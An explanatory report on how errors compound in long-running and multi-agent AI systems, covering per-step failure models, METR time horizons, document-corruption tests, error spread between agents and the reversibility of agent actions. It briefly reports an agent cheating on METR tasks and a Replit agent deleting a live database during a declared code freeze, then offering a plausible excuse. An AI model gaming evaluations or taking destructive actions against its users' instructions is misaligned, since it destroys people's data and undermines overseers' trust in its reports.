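An AI agent can take hundreds of steps in an afternoon, compared with the handful of stages in a benefits case, and often nobody looks at the results in between. Even a reliable agent will make some mistakes in that many steps, so how fast errors build up depends largely on how many it repairs and whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

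### The simplest model

Suppose an agent reconciles a charity's accounts in 100 steps. Each step succeeds with probability p, which never changes, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of getting n steps right is then pⁿ. If p is 99%, the agent gets all 100 steps right only 37% of the time.

The same formula gives the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps.

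Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they appear to. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 99% probability |
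|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

The last column matters most to anyone who plans to act on the results without checking them. An agent with a 99.9% success rate per step has an even chance of completing a 693-step task, but if 99 out of 100 tasks must succeed, they can be no longer than 10 steps.

Real agents can correct some of their mistakes. If an agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its errors before they do damage, its chance of success becomes [1 − e(1 − r)]ⁿ. When e is 1% and r is 90%, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. The agent in the first row of the table then has the same chance of success as the one in the second.

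Checking can also introduce errors. If the same agent makes one correct step in a thousand wrong while looking for mistakes, its rate of lasting errors roughly doubles, and the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing falls from 693 to 348.

An agent can repair only the errors it finds. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" sent a message to the wrong colleague, waited 81 turns for a reply, and never repaired the mistake. The agent must also still be able to undo the action, which may be impossible if another agent has already used the result.

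### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

An error at one step can make an error at the next more likely, but the simplest model leaves this out. Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions, had reason to expect this effect long before anyone built agents from language models. A program that learns to drive from an expert's laps gets almost all its examples from the middle of the road. If it drifts towards the edge, it has few or no examples to follow and becomes more likely to make another mistake.

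In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed a program that learns to imitate an expert. If the program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert would meet, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1, its expected total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as εT². The excess can grow with the square of T because an early error can spoil every step that follows.

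For example, suppose ε is one in a thousand and the car never returns to the middle of the road after its first error. The program then drives badly for an average of about 5 steps in a 100-step lap and 19 steps in a 200-step lap, almost four times as many. If it recovered immediately from every error, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. These figures are the average number of bad steps, whereas pⁿ is the probability of completing all the steps without an error.

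In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program drives, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation it gets into, including ones the expert would never have caused. The program trains on the enlarged set of examples and drives again. In a racing game, the program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of this. A program trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off, even with more data, because the laps were so alike.

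With DAgger, the agent's extra error compared with the expert grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, as long as the expert could recover quickly from one wrong move. Knowing what the expert would do next doesn't help after a mistake that can't be undone, such as driving a car off a cliff.

### Models that read their own mistakes

A language model's input at each step includes its own earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in those answers lead to more errors. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

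Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

The researchers then rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The models got turn 100 wrong more often as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, and larger models were affected too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A likely cause is that language models first learn by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of errors probably continues with another error.

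"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, largely avoided the problem. The accuracy of the thinking versions of Qwen3 at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because developers also train such models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing a task instead of continuing a text. As with DAgger, the model then practises on situations its own actions produced. Another possible reason is that these models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns helped ordinary models, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

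Thinking also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and get the right total at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simplest error model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in every 9,800 additions. These models date from 2025, and most agents now run on newer thinking models, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was.

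A model can avoid self-conditioning and still pass on an old error. If the running total is wrong at turn 50, adding every later number correctly still gives a wrong total at turn 100. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) isolated this effect in a small Qwen3 model that didn't use thinking. The model processed a ledger one record at a time and numbered each record. Without interference, it never lost count in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count once, about 100 steps into each of 20 runs. In all 20, the model was still counting from the wrong number 20 steps later. Each later step was correct given the number before it, as in Colin's case after the averaged wages entered his file.

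When Serval put the correct count in front of every message, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps. But irrelevant text before each step made the model lose count in every run. A list of the record codes the model had already seen did the same, although the list helped it recognise repeated records. A short, exact reminder of the one value that matters therefore seems safer than a long summary, at least for a model of this size.

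### Does the failure rate stay constant?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known data on how agents perform on longer tasks. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR's fitted curve puts its chance of success at 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says this isn't how long the agent itself can work, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

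In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that pⁿ could explain METR's results if each minute of human work counted as a step. An agent with a constant chance of failing per minute has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the agent's success rate, so 50% becomes 25%. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

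Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He changed his mind because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton (2026), who had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task. On this curve, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 to the power of (t/h)ᵏ, where h is the 50% horizon and k is the shape parameter. Setting k to 1 gives Ord's original model, while a value below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on.

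Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. He puts k between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, while Ord describes the values as clustering around 0.6. The table shows how much difference a k of 0.6 makes.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Success at a constant failure rate | Success when k is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% |
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% |
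| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% |

By this estimate, agents do better on long tasks than Ord first thought, but worse on short ones. If an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours failed at a constant rate, it would be 99% reliable on tasks that take a person ten minutes. If k is 0.6, it would be that reliable only on tasks that take a person about 37 seconds.

Both figures are uncertain because METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but, as Ord notes, gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. Researchers know least about the 99% horizon, which matters most for unsupervised work. METR doesn't report it because estimating it would require many more very short tasks.

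METR's data compare short tasks with long ones and don't track the chance of failure from minute to minute within a run. Hamilton reads the results as showing that agents improve as they work, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a constant failure rate for each kind. If it succeeds at 90% of the easy one-hour tasks and 10% of the hard ones, its overall success rate is 50%. At two hours, it succeeds at 81% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones. The average is 41%, higher than the 25% that a single constant failure rate would give, although the agent hasn't become any better at repairing its mistakes.

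METR's results suggest that such differences between tasks are large. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded at about a third in every attempt, failed at another third in every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. The simplest model would predict mixed results on nearly all of them. The tasks GPT-5 always failed probably required something it couldn't do, in which case running it again wouldn't help.

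The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

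People had a k of about 0.37 in Hamilton's analysis, so their success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than an agent's does. Ord had noticed a similar pattern in 2025. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would mean about 6%. People may be better than agents at catching their own mistakes. But the human figures also combine people of different ability, which could flatten the curve in the same way as a mixture of tasks.

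### Twenty edits to one document

METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure, so it doesn't measure how much damage a failed run does. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures that damage directly. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers documents from 52 kinds of work, from accounting to music notation. Every edit comes with a second edit that reverses it. For example, a model splits a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so any difference counts as damage.

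Each of 19 models completed ten such pairs, or 20 edits. On a scale where 100 means an intact document, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with 80.9, Claude 4.6 Opus with 73.1 and GPT 5.4 with 71.5. The average loss was about 25% for these three models and about 50% for all 19.

Each edit took place in a new session with no record of the model's earlier work, so errors could reach the next edit only through the document itself. A model that received a ledger with a wrong amount had no way to detect that the amount had changed.

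Documents often came through one pair of edits (a change and its reversal) almost unharmed, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single later pair, so most individual runs didn't show the slow, steady decay that the averages suggest. These large failures caused about 80% of the total damage, though half of the runs with Claude 4.6 Opus had no such failures. Someone who finds no errors in the first few edits could therefore easily miss a serious problem later.

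The risk of a first large failure also fell as the runs went on. GPT 5.4 had a large failure during the first pair of edits in 13.9% of runs. If that rate had stayed constant, about 78% of runs would have had one by the end, but only 55% did. As in METR's data, a likely reason is that some documents were much harder than others, and runs on them failed early.

Results on short tests did not reliably predict results on long ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, 91.5 and 91.1, but finished with 48.3 and 64.1. Final scores were also lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4 ended with 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. In runs extended to 100 edits, its score fell below 60, although the later edits did less damage than the earlier ones.

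Laban and colleagues also gave four models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code. All four scored slightly lower with the tools, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The tools added a lot of text for the models to read, and the edits required too much judgement for a short program to handle.

Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it without loss. The models couldn't run the code in the main test, so this ability probably comes from their training. Developers can check automatically whether a program works, so it is easy to reward a model for correct code.

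Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later cautioned against reading too much into the results. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human intervention and a simple set of tools, and says commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks between steps, software built for particular kinds of document, and human oversight. Microsoft, which employs the researchers and sells such systems, gives no figures for how much these measures help, but the argument is sound in principle. If the damage builds up at a steady rate, a check that caught nine-tenths of it after each edit would reduce a 25% loss over 20 edits to about 3%.

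The test is also artificial because people seldom ask a model to reverse the edit it has just made, and these reversals account for half of the opportunities for damage. The exact percentages will probably be out of date soon. The version of GPT 4o in the test, which was 16 months older than GPT 5.4, scored only 14.7, and stronger models have appeared since the test in early 2026. The pattern of rare, large failures may last longer than the 25% figure, because such failures also caused most of the content loss in the study's better models, although they happened less often.

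### How long a task can agents complete?

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too short to measure the best agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and none of the roughly 230 tasks took people more than 30 hours. Only five took 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

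Estimates near the limit depend heavily on small choices in the analysis. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. In another check, METR recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. The estimate dropped to 9 hours, even though this was better than the model's real record. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

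Metavert reports that METR couldn't settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The May warning applied to the old tasks, so it doesn't necessarily rule out these longer horizons. But the new measurements are also uncertain,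 because some of the task lengths are estimates. In METR's earlier set, about one estimate in five was wrong by more than a factor of four.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

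These results come mostly from tasks that a computer can score. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff didn't find any of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks also give an agent fewer signs that it has made a mistake, so it can probably repair a smaller share of its errors.

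Horizons appear to be much shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies may define tasks or success differently from METR, which could explain part of the gap. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

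## What happens to errors when AI agents pass work to one another?

An agent that works alone can usually reread its instructions. When developers divide a task among several agents, each may know only what the previous agent sent it, as the collections office in Colin's case had only a name, a sum and a due date. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of this kind to write financial reports. A Researcher agent, the only one that sees the company's filings, extracts figures from them. An Analyst then calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns them into a few hundred words of prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for consistency.

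### From a wrong number to an approved report

In the paper's example, Boeing's cost of goods sold was $63.1 billion, but the Researcher reports $71.2 billion. Anyone with the filing could correct this in seconds. The Analyst then uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3%, so a checker would now need two years' figures and have to redo the calculation. The Writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer finds the reasoning sound and approves it. The approval makes the claim look more reliable, although the Reviewer had no more evidence than the Writer.

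To measure this effect, Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the Researcher's answers to 140 questions. They raised or lowered dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then looked for suspicious claims in each agent's output without seeing the filings. Separately, a simple program compared the numbers with reference figures.

| Output examined | Errors GPT-4o caught | Errors the program caught |
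|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72% | 92% |
| Analyst | 60% | 73% |
| Writer | 53% | 65% |
| Reviewer | 51% | 67% |

Detection fell most at the first two hand-offs, when agents turned a figure into a calculation and then into prose. In the final reports, 24% of the planted errors went undetected by both methods.

Some of this decline may be harmless. In a second version of the chain, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no checks, about 39% of the planted errors disappeared before the final report. Later agents probably left out some of the figures, and a judge can't catch an error in a figure that is no longer in the text.

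Better judges help only up to a point. Four other models checked the Researcher's output, where errors are easiest to catch, and found 51% to 87% of the errors. They caught wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts, because a large change in a percentage often looks absurd, while a model can't work out by reasoning alone that Boeing's costs were $63.1 billion rather than $71.2 billion.

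### Gates at every hand-off

Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the Gemini chain. With no checks, 61% of the planted errors remained in the final report. With one check at the end, 58% remained, and with a gate at every hand-off, 16% did. With gates at every hand-off, 96 of the 140 reports contained none of the planted errors, compared with 28 with only a final check.

The first gate caught 75% of the errors, and all three gates together caught 77%. If the gates' misses had been independent, only about 11% of the errors would have passed all three (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893), but 23% did. Singh and Pawar attribute many of the misses to rounding and changes of unit.

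The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Its comparison probably exaggerates the importance of timing, because the final check could only flag an error, while the earlier checks also sent a correction to the next agent. A final check that could send the report back for rewriting might have done much better.

In about a third of the cases the gates caught, the next agent dropped the false figure but didn't use the correct one, which left a gap in the report. The gates also had an unusual advantage because they compared each figure with reference values. A bank that already had all the correct figures in a usable form would have little need for a Researcher. The experiment covers only finance, where a number is clearly right or wrong, and its models are now old.

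An agent could instead ask its predecessor to confirm a doubtful value before using it, as *AgentAsk* (2025) proposes. This doesn't require a separate set of correct answers, but the predecessor must still have the source.

### Giving later agents the original problem

Later agents can sometimes repair an error if they have enough information to redo the work. In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 maths word problems. In their chain, the first agent extracts the facts, the second sets up the calculation, the third computes the result and the fourth formats the answer. The researchers planted a false step and a wrong answer in the first agent's output, and varied how many of the later agents also received the original problem.

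The table shows the share of correct answers from four small open models, which answered without writing out their reasoning first.

| Model | One direct call | Chain, no planted error | Chain with planted error | Same, but later agents get the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 57% | 21% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 69% | 20% | 58% |
| Phi-4 | 78% | 83% | 19% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 20% | 13% | 37% |

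Giving the later agents the problem raised accuracy after the planted error by 23 to 39 percentage points. Most of the gain came from giving it to the second agent. On Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 21% to 53% when only the second agent had the problem, and to 60% when all three later agents did. When the researchers replaced every word of the problem with a blank, accuracy was only 19%, so the longer prompt didn't explain the gain.

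Agents that had the full record of earlier agents' messages still did better when they also received the problem. The record contained the planted error but not the problem itself.

An extra agent that inspects the work also needs to see the problem. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher with an inspector that could see the problem than with one that couldn't. On the two Qwen models, the inspector that couldn't see the problem didn't change any item's result. When there was no planted error to find, that inspector lowered accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama. These results help explain the success reported in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), where an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents. Bu and colleagues point out that this inspector could read the chat history, which gave it access to the problem.

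The results also cast doubt on dividing such tasks at all. Without a planted error, one call to the same model clearly beat the four-stage chain on three of the four models, and the difference on the fourth, Phi-4, could be due to chance. A three-stage chain did about as well as one call. Returning the problem therefore helped partly by undoing the damage caused by splitting the task. On Qwen3-14B, it raised the accuracy of a chain with no planted error from 57% to 87%.

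It isn't clear how many real systems are as restrictive as these chains. Singh and Pawar write that in the usual design, each agent sees only its predecessor's text, but Bu and colleagues write that no widely used toolkit works this way by default and that AutoGen and MetaGPT, for example, pass on more. Developers can still build a strict chain with these toolkits, and a long task may force them to shorten what each agent receives.

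### When an error doesn't spread

Other experiments found much smaller effects. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors in six kinds of agent team, including chains, debates and votes. The teams answered questions that required facts from several documents. An error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in the agents' shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

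This is likely because when only one agent received the error, the others still had a clean version of the task. The teams also had less accuracy to lose than the stronger chains in Bu and colleagues' experiment. With one model, for instance, an error in the shared input cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a team of fully connected agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a team with a feedback loop.

The effect of an error also depends on the kind of task. Bu and colleagues found that a planted error barely affected tasks with yes-or-no answers. On Llama, the error did no detectable harm even in the maths chain, but that chain solved only 20% of the problems to begin with.

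A test of agents' memory provides more direct evidence that a second source limits the damage. When *MemDoctor* (2026) distorted a stored record, the failure rate rose by 68 percentage points if the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points if other records or images still supported the right answer. The test didn't involve hand-offs between agents, but an agent that reads a false record is in much the same position as one that receives a false message.

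Whether an error spreads also depends on who distributes the information. In experiments reported in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a planted error passed down a chain from one agent to the next. A coordinator can contain a worker's error by checking the result against independent evidence. But according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a coordinator can also send the same false premise to every worker, or omit a worker's correct finding from its summary.

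### Do teams multiply errors?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave single agents and four kinds of team the same computing budget and compared them on six sets of tasks. They report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator.

These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the length of the agents' logs, so 17.2 doesn't mean that a team made 17 times as many mistakes. Teams of separate agents failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, a failure rate about 1.2 times as high. The separate agents also worked in parallel and their answers were joined together at the end, so the 17.2 figure doesn't measure errors passing down a chain. Once the researchers accounted for other features of a team, the amplification figure by itself didn't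 significantly predict the team's performance.

Teams in which a coordinator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while teams whose agents worked separately made 4.6% more. But fewer factual errors didn't necessarily lead to more completed tasks. Teams with a coordinator succeeded 46.3% of the time and single agents 46.6%, probably because communication used up computing time that the agents could have spent on the task.

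Teams did best when agents could work on different parts of a task at the same time. In financial analysis, where one agent could read filings while another followed the news, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for single agents. In a Minecraft crafting test, where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. One team assigned an agent to research a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

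### Agents that make the same mistakes

Comparing agents' answers is less useful if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

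Suppose a second model checks the first by answering the same questions and flagging any differences. If the second model also errs on half of the questions the first got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, 30% of the first model's mistakes pass the check. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, about 17% would pass.

Models from the same company were more likely to agree on wrong answers, but so were accurate models from different companies. Choosing two of the best models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check. When models judged other models' answers, they overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same one.

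Adding more models doesn't necessarily correct errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but it was often outvoted.

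These studies used multiple-choice questions. Open-ended work allows many more wrong answers, so agents doing it may agree on mistakes less often.

### When checking is nobody's job

In a team, each agent can also do its own part well while none of them checks the whole. This resembles what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which a person who would act if alone does less when others could act too. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in teams of Claude models.

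In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases required treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445.

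In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that couldn't contact one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

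Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data or to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. No coder was responsible for checking the whole program, much as no senior HMRC official was responsible for approving the move of the payroll check.

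A second task, a news recommender that had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation, gave less support to this explanation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in this task, 3 points, but the largest in the sepsis task. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. A lower safety score in either task isn't purely an error, because the goals conflicted and teams that did worse on safety usually did better on cost or views. Srinivasan and colleagues chose the single agent's balance as the standard.

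Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions mentioned safety. A group chat sometimes helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and put one coder in charge of meeting it, with permission to change anyone's code. In the sepsis task, the specification alone didn't make teams test the program more often, but it seems to have helped a little by making each coder more cautious about its own part.

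## Which agent actions can be undone?

If an error gets past every gate between agents, the harm depends largely on how much of its effect someone can reverse. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates what an agent believes from what it has changed in the world. An agent's beliefs are the text the model reads at each step, which consists of instructions, results and notes. A developer can always delete the text that followed a mistake and let the agent continue from there, but this doesn't unsend an email, restore a deleted file or change back the account name in the "Alex Turner" run.

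A reset can even cause new errors. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *Task-State Governance* that a checkpoint (a saved state) "is not time travel". An agent that returns to a checkpoint from before it paid an invoice has no record of the payment and may pay again.

### Restoring, compensating and disclosing

Suppose an agent misreads a message from Farah, a consultant, and postpones her client briefing by a day. It moves the calendar entry, changes her flight, and emails the client the new date, with her internal price list attached by mistake.

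Farah can restore the calendar entry exactly. She can only compensate for the flight change, which means taking a further step that leads to an acceptable result with some loss. The airline will put her back on the original flight for $80, which she won't get back. The email is partly irreversible because she can correct the date but can't make the client forget her prices. A backup can restore a deleted file, but it can't remove a copy of disclosed information that someone else now has.

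Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent message. Zhai and colleagues hold that the sender can compensate for an email with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, treat any intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. A correction can compensate for Farah's wrong date but not for her price list, so the right label depends on what the message contains.

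Zhai and colleagues also argue that a better model can't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it. Only different tools can, such as a booking service that allows free cancellation. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions, so it's more a clarification than a discovery. Still, it distinguishes making fewer mistakes from making mistakes easier to repair, two goals that are easy to confuse.

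### Five classes for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools from 20 servers into five classes. The servers are programs that connect agents to files, databases and services such as GitHub and Stripe.

| Class | What it takes to undo the action | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the tool changes nothing | 333 | 62.1% |
| Restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | 31 | 5.8% |
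| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | 18 | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or effort without a clear limit | 39 | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | No action can undo it or make up for it | 115 | 21.5% |

An action counts as restorable only if someone recorded the complete earlier state, the agent can restore that state on its own, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Few tools meet all three conditions. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are labeled "irreversible".

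That figure is partly a result of cautious labeling. Each label describes the broadest effect a tool can have, so a tool that can run any command to change a database counts as irreversible even when someone uses it to correct one spelling mistake. Waghmare and Sufi were able to reverse such a change in their tests because they had saved the old value first.

The labels are also drafts that the researchers wrote with AI help. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft in 75 cases, were stricter in 67 and more lenient in six. The check wasn't independent, because he co-wrote the paper and mostly approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. The sample deliberately included every tool from the two smallest classes, so the match rate of about half doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole list.

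The review suggests that "restorable" is the least reliable label. The sample contained all 31 tools with that draft label, but Sufi gave it to only two tools. Many disagreements were about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which tool descriptions often don't specify.

### How an undo can destroy later work

Suppose an agent wrongly rewrites the second paragraph of a shared report at ten o'clock, and a colleague adds a fifth paragraph at eleven. At noon the owner notices the agent's mistake and restores the copy from before ten, which undoes the mistake but also deletes the colleague's paragraph.

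Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four versions of a text file. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's later work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's paragraph in all four. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

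The same problem arose in other software. In one database test, the agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the new row. In Git, which records successive versions of a project, the standard command for undoing the latest change removed a contributor's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's change in place. An undo therefore has to remove the mistake and keep the legitimate work that came after it.

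Even a trivial action can be reversible in one setting but not in another. When the researchers closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a formatted editor was lost in all three.

### How often do deployed agents act irreversibly?

In the study of agents at work described earlier, Anthropic judged 0.8% of tool calls irreversible. That is far below the 21.5% of tools labeled irreversible, mainly because the first figure counts calls and the second counts tools. An agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends, so most calls are to tools that change nothing. The definitions of "irreversible" also differ.

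Even a small share of irreversible calls can affect many tasks. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of 100-call tasks would include at least one. The true share of tasks is probably lower because irreversible calls cluster in certain tasks. For example, a customer service agent may send emails all day, while a coding agent may send none.

The figure may also be low because of what people used agents for at the time. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and programmers usually keep their files under version control, which lets them undo edits. Anthropic sampled individual calls, which gives extra weight to long coding sessions with many small edits. The irreversible share could rise as agents take on more sales, finance and customer service work.

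About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. But Anthropic found that its model often overestimated how much people were involved. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some actions were real or part of a test.

### The database behind a code freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

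The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can write a plausible reason for an action whether or not it is the true one. It is clearer that a chance to prevent the damage was missed. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, according to AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*, but an agent working on the development version could still reach the live data.

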